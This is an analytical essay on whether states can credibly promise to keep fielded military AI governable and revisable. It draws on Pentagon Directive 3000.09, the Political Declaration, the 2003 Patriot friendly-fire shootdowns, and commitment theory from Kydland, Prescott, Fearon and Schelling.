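# Can States Credibly Promise to Keep Fielded Military AI Governable and Revisable?

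## Background: what states have promised about military AI

Military AI is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise take human intelligence, such as recognising a vehicle in drone footage, predicting when an engine will fail or recommending a target. A system is fielded when units receive it for real use. Since 2020, governments have promised in a series of documents that the military AI they field will stay under control. People should be able to notice in time when a fielded system goes wrong and switch it off (governable), and its owner should be able to retest, change, restrict or withdraw it later at a cost the owner will bear (revisable).

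Much of the public record is American. The US Department of Defense, commonly known as the Pentagon, publishes its rules on autonomous weapons, and US officials drafted one of the main international pledges. (Since September 2025 the Pentagon has also used the name Department of War.)

### Who picks the target

The Pentagon classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets, not by how sophisticated the software is, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for US legislators.

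An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons whose operator can watch and halt an attack but does not have to start it. Real cases are hard to confirm. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The wreckage held an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that the drone had guided itself. They may well be right, but a drone without an antenna could also have flown to a point its launch crew had chosen beforehand.

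A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that an operator has selected. The standard example is the "fire and forget" missile. A person selects a target, such as a tank, and launches the missile, which then steers itself there.

A decision-support system proposes targets or actions, which people may accept or reject, and does not itself fire anything. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026) reports that general-purpose systems such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT can sift large amounts of data and help troops identify likely targets, as in the 2026 war with Iran. Most decision support is more routine. In a commentary on the 2023 Political Declaration, Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official who helped develop it, and the military lawyer Chris Jenks list payroll, recruitment and promotion among the uses that the Declaration covers (*The Political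 Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, 2023).

The distinction between software that advises and software that decides matters to people who have had to make the decision themselves. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same conclusion, and he authorised his men to shoot. They fired on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat, where it would have to tell a child playing by a road from one planting a bomb.

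In practice, the line between the two is getting harder to draw. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole "kill chain" (the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system once software runs it. The speed of recent operations gives the argument some force. US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked in parallel, so the average does not show how long an officer looked at each target. But at that pace, an outsider may learn little from the label "decision support" about how much deciding people did. The label also matters because the Pentagon's directive on autonomy excludes systems that are not weapons, while the Political Declaration includes them.

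### Treaties, pledges and directives

A treaty creates legal duties between its parties, and a party that violates them breaks the law even if no court can force it to comply. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on particular kinds of arms, but that forum works by consensus and its members have not even agreed on a definition. The general law of war still applies to AI as it does to any other means of fighting.

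The Political Declaration is a non-binding pledge. Steene and Jenks state that it neither adds to nor alters any state's obligations under international law. Other states will think less of a state that breaks the pledge, but they cannot sue over the breach.

Directive 3000.09 is an internal policy that binds the Pentagon's staff, but the Pentagon can rewrite or withdraw it. The directive gives other governments no right to complain if that happens, though Congress has required the defense secretary to notify its defense committees of any change within 30 days.

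A commitment with more legal weight is not necessarily more reliable. A state may follow its own rules more consistently than its agreements with others, and a foreign government that wants to know how the US military will behave might learn more from the directive than from the pledge. However, no outsider has standing to insist that the US follow the directive.

### Timeline

- November 2012: Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules for autonomy in weapon systems.
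- 2020: The Pentagon adopted a set of ethical principles for AI, one of which, on unintended bias, later supplied the basis for a paragraph of the Political Declaration.
- January 2023: The Pentagon reissued the directive, a revision that Michael Horowitz, the official presenting it, described as "not a major policy change", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported.
- February 2023: The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, whose "Call to Action" won the support of about sixty countries.
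- November 2023: The US State Department formally issued the Political Declaration, which Washington had unveiled at The Hague in February and which 58 states had endorsed a year later.
- 2024: South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit in Seoul, and about sixty countries endorsed its "Blueprint for Action".
- 2026: Spain hosted the third REAIM summit in A Coruña, where only thirty-five countries, with neither the United States nor China among them, endorsed "Pathways to Action".
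- June 2026: President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year from then on.

The endorsement figures for the summits come from *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, by Horowitz and Kahn. Horowitz presented the 2023 directive and has since left government. He and Kahn see the drop in endorsements at A Coruña as a symptom of the wider split between Washington and its allies, and they worry that diplomacy is becoming disconnected from what armies do. They write that UN talks proceed at the pace of international bureaucracy while states are already experimenting with AI and in some cases deploying it at scale.

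### Field now, correct later

Governments are fielding military AI before their societies have settled what it may do. Even the term "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning, which Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which the US government does not support. In September 2026, American and Russian negotiators at the UN secured the deletion of a draft rule that would have required a person to verify an AI-selected target before a strike, according to *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, the Ukrainian agency UNN's summary of reporting by *The Washington Post*.

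Americans also disagree about limits on military AI. Anthropic wanted a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the company must allow every use the Pentagon deemed lawful. The dispute went to court, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). A Senate bill from the same summer would bar the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define those levels.

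Hegseth justifies going ahead anyway by the need for speed. In a January 2026 memo he wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, that "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*). Alignment here means how well an AI system's behavior matches what the people responsible for it want. The memo gave the department's flagship AI projects six months to reach a first demonstration by users (Department of War, 2026). The Decoder found that a later strategy paper, which covers warships and Marine Corps units, repeats the trade-off between speed and alignment. The strategy calls for AI models that keep working aboard ship when an enemy has cut communications, which is also when a headquarters ashore would find it hardest to correct them.

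The argument for fielding imperfect systems quickly depends on the military being able to fix them afterwards, since speed alone would be a thin justification. Hegseth applied this reasoning to weapons in general in November 2025. Inside Defense's *Hegseth warns defense companies to get on board with major acquisition transformation* reports that he told the companies the Pentagon was open to buying "the 85% solution" and working with them over time towards the full one. In an October 2026 letter, the officials who run Project Agincourt, his programme for speeding up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems, applied the idea to those systems. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes their statement that competitions, exercises and combat performance "will determine which systems scale, and which are cut". The president's June order, the White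 House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also combines speed with correction. It tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and says the AI they adopt must be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed".

The argument deserves to be taken seriously, because waiting can also get people killed. Drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, and an army that put off adopting them while its parliament debated would have lost more soldiers. The US government maintains that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians, in which case delay also leads to more civilian deaths. Some faults will show up only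 in use, and it is unclear whether society could settle the rules first and keep them settled. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be outdated six months after its adoption.

The justification for fielding a system early depends on whether its owner keeps the promise to correct it later. As an invented example, suppose that settling the open questions first would delay a system by two years, and that an army loses 10 units of military value each year without it, so waiting loses 20. Suppose also that the version available now has a flaw that does 4 units of harm a year until it is corrected. If the army corrects the flaw after two years, the harm is 8 and fielding early was the better choice. If the correction takes five years, the harm is 20 and the two options are equal. If the system serves for thirty years and nobody ever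 corrects it, the harm is 120, six times the value lost by waiting.

A state that keeps its promise repairs the system but does not undo the harm already done. Early in the war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their data listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date. NOTUS mentions the strike in connection with the military's use of AI to find targets, but does not show that the software was to blame. Whatever the cause, updating the database afterwards did nothing for the people in the school. The calculation above therefore makes early fielding look better than it is when the harm consists of deaths, because nobody can offset deaths so neatly against military value.

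To keep its promise to withdraw faulty AI, the Pentagon must also be willing to drop systems that do not work, and its record on this is poor. Hegseth's case for faster buying draws on years of complaints about the old system. One of them, as the Council on Foreign Relations summarises it, is that the armed services keep funding equipment that operators and planners no longer want, sometimes because the rules require it. His reforms may fix this, but they have not done so yet.

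Someone also has to monitor military AI after it is deployed. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a review of ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. Officials on six of the projects had identified risks in using them in the field. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, although the Pentagon's 2021 guidelines call for monitoring, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The review covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, when officials may not yet have considered monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the guidelines are a memo and not a formal department instruction.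 In 2023 the Pentagon office that helps to teach project teams about the guidelines had permission to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

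## What it means for a fielded system to be governable and revisable

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI, one of which is that AI should be "governable". Its promises included monitoring after deployment, which officials on some projects could not vouch for. The Department of Defense's current Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), reproduces the "governable" principle. Under it, the Pentagon undertakes to build AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to keep the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that show "unintended behavior".

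NATO's members endorsed a similar principle in 2021. They added "appropriate human-machine interaction" and called for "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation", which makes shutdown one possible step among several.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is looser still. It says states should adopt "appropriate safeguards" against failures, "such as" the ability to detect unintended consequences and to respond, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". Deactivation is only one example of a response, and the ability to respond is itself only an example of a safeguard. An earlier version, reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, was firmer and said states should design military AI so that it can be disengaged or deactivated.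 Under the final text, a state could adopt some other safeguard, such as using a system only over open sea, and claim to have kept its promise.

The looser wording is defensible. The Declaration covers payroll software as well as weapons, and the best response to a payroll fault may be to restore last month's version. The Declaration's "should" is also firmer than it looks, because the endorsing states add that they "will" implement the measures.

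All three texts promise an ability, but none sets a deadline for using it. All three also use "unintended" behaviour as the trigger, which leaves room for argument when software does exactly what its programmers specified but the specification was wrong. The directive's glossary defines an unintended engagement, roughly as the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, but does not define unintended behaviour.

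### Reliability, judgment and accountability

A reliable system does what its designers meant it to do, and the Pentagon and NATO promise to test for that throughout the life cycle. Reliability does not make a system governable. If a simple homing missile hits the chosen tank 99 times in 100, its operator still cannot call it back on the shot that goes wrong. A much less reliable system may be governable if its crew can see each fault and stop the system.

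Under Directive 3000.09, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. An officer might meet this requirement before launch by choosing the area, time and type of target. Tan notes that US diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the surroundings. Whether a system is governable depends on what people can still do after the officer has made those choices.

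Accountability concerns who answers for the result. An inquiry can name the officer responsible for a strike that nobody could have stopped.

The directive comes closest to fully defining control in its glossary entry for "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon systems. Their operators must be able to step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This deadline is absent from the general principle, and other autonomous weapons do not have to meet it.

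### Conditions for control

Whether people can control a system depends on circumstances that change from day to day, so the word "governable" is more useful when it is broken into conditions that an inspector could test:

- Somebody notices the fault, with or without the help of monitoring software.
- A person who knows about the fault has the authority to act.
- A working link carries the order to the system.
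- There is enough time left for the order to matter.
- Stopping the system does less harm than letting it run.

The system is governable only when all five conditions hold at once. For example, if each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only about 59% of the time. In war they are unlikely to be independent, because jamming that blocks an operator's order may also block the video that would have shown the fault.

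Before the Pentagon fields an autonomous weapon that goes through senior review, officials must verify that "a monitoring regime is in place". The institutions behind the department's wider promises are weaker. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April 2026, and that the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to KJZZ, four of the ten officials surveyed by auditors said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines. These problems don't prove that a particular weapon has gone unwatched, but they suggest that news of a fault might take a long time to reach someone whose job is to look for it.

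People may all see a problem and still lack the authority to act on it. Military Times reports that Don Bacon, a Republican congressman from Nebraska, told a 2025 hearing that the Pentagon has no shortage of people in charge but often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". An operator who must ask a headquarters for permission to stop a system depends on someone there being reachable and willing to grant it.

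Stopping can also be dangerous. An air-defence battery that shuts down during a missile attack will not hit any friendly aircraft, but it leaves the troops behind it unprotected.

### When a human veto stops existing

The time condition is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose a battery's radar picks up a missile 14 km away, flying straight at it at 700 metres a second. The missile will arrive in 20 seconds. The software will fire an interceptor unless the operator cancels, and the operator needs 12 seconds to notice the alert, check it against other information, decide and press the button. That leaves 8 seconds to spare.

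If the missile flies at 1,400 metres a second, it covers the 14 km in 10 seconds, and the operator, who needs 12, cannot finish. The operator therefore loses the veto once the missile flies faster than about 1,170 metres a second. In practice the limit is lower, because the interceptor also needs time to fly. If it must launch 5 seconds before impact, the limit is about 820 metres a second.

| Missile speed (metres a second) | Seconds until impact | Seconds left after a 12-second veto | Seconds left if the interceptor must also leave 5 seconds before impact |
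|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 20 | 8 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 2 | −3 |
| 1,400 | 10 | −2 | −7 |

The crew, cancel button and written procedure are the same in every row. A government could truthfully say that the battery has a human veto, but that assurance would have value only against slow missiles.

An army can give operators some more time to intervene by using a longer-range radar or an interceptor that they can abort in flight. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, lists aborting an interceptor among the options available to operators of the Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks that engagements against ballistic missiles are too fast and complicated for people to take part directly, and that operators who interfere too much during a mass attack could be overwhelmed.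 Against such targets, people have to exercise control earlier, by deciding when to put the battery in automatic mode and what it may fire at. This form of human judgment may be adequate, but a government should not describe it as the ability to stop the system.

### What it takes to revise a fielded system

Revising a system usually takes months or years, and the owner needs access to the code and the data behind it, the capacity to retest, a contract that permits changes, and a substitute to fall back on.

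Access begins with knowing what is in the software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since September 2026, that requires Pentagon software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. A person must also approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects safety or security. These rules concern software that AI helps to write, which is only part of military AI, but an engineer would need records like these to trace a fault to its origin.

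The directive requires officials to verify, before they field a reviewed weapon, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough for "timely correction" of behaviour that shows up later. But any change after the initial operational testing must also go through testing to make sure that it has not degraded critical safety features, and some changes may require a new test of the whole system. Thorough testing can therefore delay a correction. Hawley also complains that Pentagon programmes tend to run one way, from requirements to development to testing to use, like an "irreversible waterfall", and that there is rarely time or money to go back. On paper, Hegseth's plan to buy an 85% solution and improve it addresses that complaint.

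An army can own a drone without having the contractual right to alter its software. If the software has a fault, the army must pay whatever the supplier charges to correct it, or live with it if the supplier has closed or no longer employs anyone who understands the code.

A threat to withdraw a system is not credible if nothing can replace it. The Defense Science Board (2005), an expert committee that advises the defense secretary, expected Patriot to remain the main US air and missile defence well into the future, even though the Pentagon planned to move to a successor by about 2015. Whatever faults the board found, the realistic choice was therefore to repair Patriot.

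Even when all these conditions are met, the owner has to want the repair enough to fund it. The same panel found that the system US forces used to identify friendly aircraft had performed very poorly in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, as it had in many earlier exercises. The panel was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support to be properly fixed.

### The system, the rule and the decision to field

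When officials say that they can revise military AI, they may mean changing the system's software, sensors or displays. They may also mean changing the rules on who may use it, in what mode and against what, or withdrawing it from units that have come to rely on it. A commander can change a rule in an afternoon. New software takes longer, and withdrawal is usually the most expensive of the three.

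Some safeguards exist only as rules. Tan observes that some weapons capable of full autonomy are semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets by themselves, but the American company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack. If that requirement is only procedural, the army that owns the drones could turn them into autonomous weapons without changing any code. Under Directive 3000.09, American commanders would first need specific approval for such a change, but that requirement is also a rule, and the Pentagon can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

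So a state that can revise a rule can also drop the safeguard. Under President Trump's June 2026 order to update the directive, the Pentagon could tighten the definitions, as Tan recommends, or remove restrictions, and a foreign government cannot tell from the order which to expect. Freezing the rules would not solve this, because they may be bad rules. A state can reduce the problem by letting a field commander tighten a rule at once while requiring more signatures and more time to loosen it. Anyone weighing a promise that military AI is "revisable" should ask which of the three the state is offering to revise, and who can revise it in which direction.

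### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a good test of these definitions because it combined automation, human supervision and several rounds of correction. A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises it, while one in automatic mode fires unless an operator stops it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew. The British inquiry, published as the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot software had classified the descending plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they reflected models from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should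 have answered the battery's electronic query, had a fault unknown to its crew. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the soldiers there could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at another battery.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had the authority to hold fire, but their rules also allowed them to shoot in self-defence. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

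Of the conditions above, the crew had the authority, the controls and a little time. But they did not notice the fault, and their training gave them little reason to look for one. The software had followed its instructions, so this would not count as a system failure under a narrow reading of "unintended behaviour", but it plainly would under the directive's definition of an unintended engagement.

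After the Tornado's loss, commanders revised a rule. According to Hawley, they ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone took a second look. On 2 April a false missile track appeared, which investigators later traced to radar interference. A battalion-level officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order caused a launch. The interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

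US Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), described a different sequence, in which two batteries and a command centre all mistook the plane for a missile, their reports reinforced one another, and the command centre ordered the launch. Hawley also recalls that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, whereas Central Command's spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted. The board may have recommended a punishment that nobody imposed. The disagreement about the launch matters more. If Central Command was right, people made a bad decision on bad information, but if Hawley was right, nobody decided to fire, and a rule meant to add human control had changed the effect of a familiar order without the officer realising or remembering it. Hawley knew the system very well, but he had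 also warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he may be inclined to see its effects.

The Defense Science Board had much the same diagnosis of the automation. It described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic", with operators trained to trust the software, and said that this design suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. It also shot down two friendly aircraft, a Tornado and an F/A-18. That was about one fatal mistake for every 20,500 flights, but 18% of Patriot's eleven engagements. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a very low error rate can make a large share of the alarms false, and a crew that trusts every alarm will shoot down friendly aircraft.

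The board wanted more operator involvement, and new software, displays and training to make it possible. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that an Army Research Laboratory team had also called for more effective operator control and more expert crews. The board nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It counted eight of the nine engagements against ballistic missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable one, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. A commander who had switched Patriot off after the Tornado's loss would have saved White but might have lost many more people to a missile.

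The US Air Force came close to doing that after White's death. It barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can get approval. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

The Army later added oversight to the chain of decisions and trained crews to question the software's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer, that operators moved on before they became truly proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Mistaken shots at friendly aircraft have also continued. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after misidentifying it as a Houthi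 missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, though both crew members survived.

### A loitering munition that loses its link

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Enemy jamming can cut its radio link, as often happens in Ukraine, and then nobody can switch it off. Its behavior after that depends on instructions written earlier.

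Engineers might program a munition to abort when its link to the operator fails, by landing or destroying itself in a safe place. This guards against the loss of contact, but an enemy who knows about it can defeat the weapon by jamming the link. They might let the munition continue towards a target that an operator has already selected, as earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could, according to Tan. It remains semi-autonomous, since a person chose the target, but it is no longer governable, because nobody can call off the attack if a school bus stops beside the target. Or they might let it search for a target itself, which would make it an autonomous weapon. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya engaging targets without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that they were fully autonomous, though the manufacturer disputes this.

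The directive does not settle whether a weapon must stop when jamming cuts its link to the operator. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or ask the operator before continuing, so if the link is down, it must end the engagement. But this rule does not require a jammed munition to stop while it is still within its area and time limit. The directive lists jamming among the causes of failure and requires designers to reduce the resulting risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which leaves them to decide how much risk is acceptable.

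In an example from Tan, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter in the 20 minutes or so before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one. Someone could ask an officer if the link to the swarm is working, but otherwise the swarm will follow whatever a programmer chose in advance, perhaps without ever having considered the question.

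The munition may still be revisable. If its owner learns that jammed drones have been hitting the wrong vehicles, engineers can change the instructions in every drone still in storage. The change doesn't reach drones already in the air, so a government that correctly says it can fix its drones between missions may be wrong to suggest that it controls them throughout each one.

### A targeting tool that the staff cannot do without

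Software that proposes targets seems easier to control, because someone can shut down the server it runs on. Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017, automatically detects and identifies objects in images and video to help commands find them in near real time, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

A fielded tool is hard to switch off if the headquarters has cut the staff who could do its work. Suppose a headquarters had 100 analysts, who together examined 50 possible targets a day. It adopts a targeting tool, cuts the staff to 20 and now handles 500 targets a day. If the tool develops a fault and the commander switches it off, 20 analysts working at the old rate can examine 10 targets a day. That is a fiftieth of what the headquarters now expects and a fifth of what it managed before it had the tool. The real figure would probably be lower, because people lose skills they do not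 use. Hawley describes this loss among operators of automated systems, and it also affects pilots who rely too heavily on automated controls.

The commander in this example has the authority, the link and plenty of time, but the last condition fails. In the middle of a campaign, the commander may believe, perhaps correctly, that stopping the tool would lead to more deaths than leaving it running. Only a very serious fault would then lead anyone to act, and a modest bias in the proposed targets may never be serious enough. The staff may not notice such a bias anyway, because people tend to accept a machine's suggestions too readily, a habit known as automation bias. Under the Declaration, states should train personnel against this habit.

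Armies can make the choice less drastic by designing the tool so that staff can turn off one function, such as the identification of a single type of vehicle, or return to an earlier version that worked. The directive requires something like this for weapons, whose operators must have clear procedures for deactivating system functions, but it does not apply to software that only proposes targets. To be able to switch off the whole tool, a headquarters must also keep enough analysts practiced in working without it. It must pay them even in years when the software appears to work well, when their salaries will be an obvious thing to cut.

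## What makes a state's promise credible

Keeping analysts in practice, or retesting a weapon after every software change, costs money every year. A government may sincerely promise to do these things and later not want to, so its sincerity isn't enough reason for other governments to believe the promise. A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because its maker will still want to keep it when the time comes, or will have no choice. Economists and political scientists have studied such commitments since the 1950s, mostly in relation to prices, taxes and wars, but much of their reasoning also applies to pledges about weapons.

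### Why a sincere promise can fail

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even an honest, far-sighted and well-informed government can break its promises. Suppose a government does not want people to build houses on a flood plain, and announces that it will never pay for dams and levees there. Builders expect that once the houses exist, the government will prefer to protect them, so they build, and the government pays for the levees. If the builders had believed the announcement, they would not have built there, and the government would not have needed to pay for levees.

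Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, at each point, the government does what is best given what has already happened and given that it will choose the same way later. The best plan to announce is often inconsistent, because people act today on what they expect future officials to do, but nothing makes those officials take that influence into account when they choose.

A promise to withdraw faulty weapons has the same weakness. Suppose a fielded weapon has a fault that will do 6 units of harm if left in service. Withdrawing it costs 3 units if the army has kept a substitute in working order and 10 if it has not, and keeping the substitute costs 1. The best plan is to keep the substitute and withdraw the weapon, at a total cost of 4. But if the army drops the substitute to save money, the government must choose between 6 units of harm and a withdrawal that costs 10, so it will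 leave the weapon in service. An army that foresees this, and that does not bear most of the harm itself, has little reason to pay for the substitute. The result is 6 units of harm, even though the government meant its promise.

Governments can sometimes escape this trap by setting rules in advance. Once an invention exists, the public would benefit if the government cancelled the patent and let everyone copy it. Governments instead fix the length of patents beforehand, and inventors rely on it. Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers often do better by following rules than by choosing the best action each time. According to *Rules vs. Discretion*, an introduction from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, a rule may prescribe different responses to different circumstances, as long as policymakers fix them beforehand. An army could adopt a rule that a drone may not fly near civilians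 if it misidentifies more than 2 vehicles in 100 in its yearly test. A later government could still repeal the rule, but it could not claim to be following it while ignoring the test.

Kydland and Prescott were writing about a government and its own citizens. The problem is worse when a promise must convince possible enemies and no court or police force stands above both sides. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) says states face a commitment problem when they cannot reach a bargain they would all prefer to fighting because at least one would have an incentive to break it. He notes that if some authority could enforce agreements, states could commit to using their weapons only for defence.

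In Fearon's account, a promise can lack credibility even when states understand each other's motives perfectly. Before 1914, Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans so that Germany and Austria would not attack while Russia was still relatively weak. But everyone could see that a stronger Russia would have reason to push harder, so the promise was not worth proposing. With a pledge about weapons, a rival will likewise look at what the promiser could gain later, however friendly its present officials are. Software makes this problem worse because an army may be able to change what a drone does without building anything new. If only a rule stops a drone from choosing its own targets, a cautious rival has to plan for a drone that does choose them.

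Fearon also argues that a large enough advantage from striking first can leave no settlement that both sides would keep, even though both would prefer peace. If a state has a 60% chance of winning when it attacks first and a 40% chance when its rival does, the difference is 20 points. If a war would cost the two sides a combined 30% of the value of what they are disputing, there are still settlements that neither would gain by breaking. With the same cost of war, a difference of 50 points would leave no such settlement. Weapons that attack without waiting for a person might widen the difference, but by how much is a guess. Fearon doubts that the extreme case is common, and thinks that even in July 1914 European leaders did not reason that way. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often leaves fewer workable bargains, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

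A rising state can sometimes solve its commitment problem by giving up part of its new strength. For weapons, this would mean leaving out a capability, such as software that recognises targets, instead of promising not to use it. Other states would find this more believable, but the rising state would give up more military strength.

### How a state can bind itself

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) argued that negotiators should generally make their positions believable by giving up freedom of choice in a way the other side can see. He recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school and later saw it used repeatedly during five years of negotiations over foreign aid and military matters.

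His best-known example concerns a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows what it is worth to him, so she has no reason to believe his claim that he will go no higher. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, so he will refuse it.

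Schelling describes a buyer who commits to a maximum price by betting a third person that he won't pay more. The seller can offer the third person a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, so the commitment is only as firm as that person's refusal to renegotiate. A defense ministry that promises in its own policy to keep its weapons under control can release itself without paying anyone. A legislature is harder to move, as in Schelling's example of American negotiators whose position rests on a law that Congress will evidently not meet in time to change.

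A reputation can serve the same purpose as the bet, and is sometimes the only thing a state can stake. But Schelling pointed out that this works only if other people know both what the state promised and what it did. Anyone can read a pledge to keep drones under human control, but a foreign government would find it much harder to learn whether a crew still had a working link to the drone that hit a particular truck.

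Schelling thought commitments were more convincing when they rested on a principle than on a point along a scale, since a scale offers few natural places to stop. "A person chooses every target" is a principle, while "appropriate levels of human judgment" is closer to a scale that a government could move along a little at a time. Vague terms also make it easier for a negotiator to back down by reinterpreting what he originally said.

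Some commitments are physical. Schelling mentions time locks on bank vaults and trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. A robber gains nothing by threatening someone who cannot open the door. Engineers could similarly give a weapon a cut-off that the unit in the field cannot remove, though the army presumably employs others who could remove it.

The comparison with bargaining is limited because Schelling was largely concerned with threats, and a leader whose threat succeeds never has to carry it out. A state that promises to keep its weapons governable has to spend money on this every day, and keeping the promise well requires spending more.

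Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can use costs to show they mean what they say. Leaders tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through, typically because voters or legislators would punish them. They sink costs by paying up front, for example to mobilise troops. A minister who tells parliament that no drone will attack without a person's approval is tying his hands, if parliament would find out about a breach and care. A minister who pays for test ranges and monitoring staff is sinking costs. That spending is evidence that the government values control now, but it does not penalise a later government that lets the test ranges decay.

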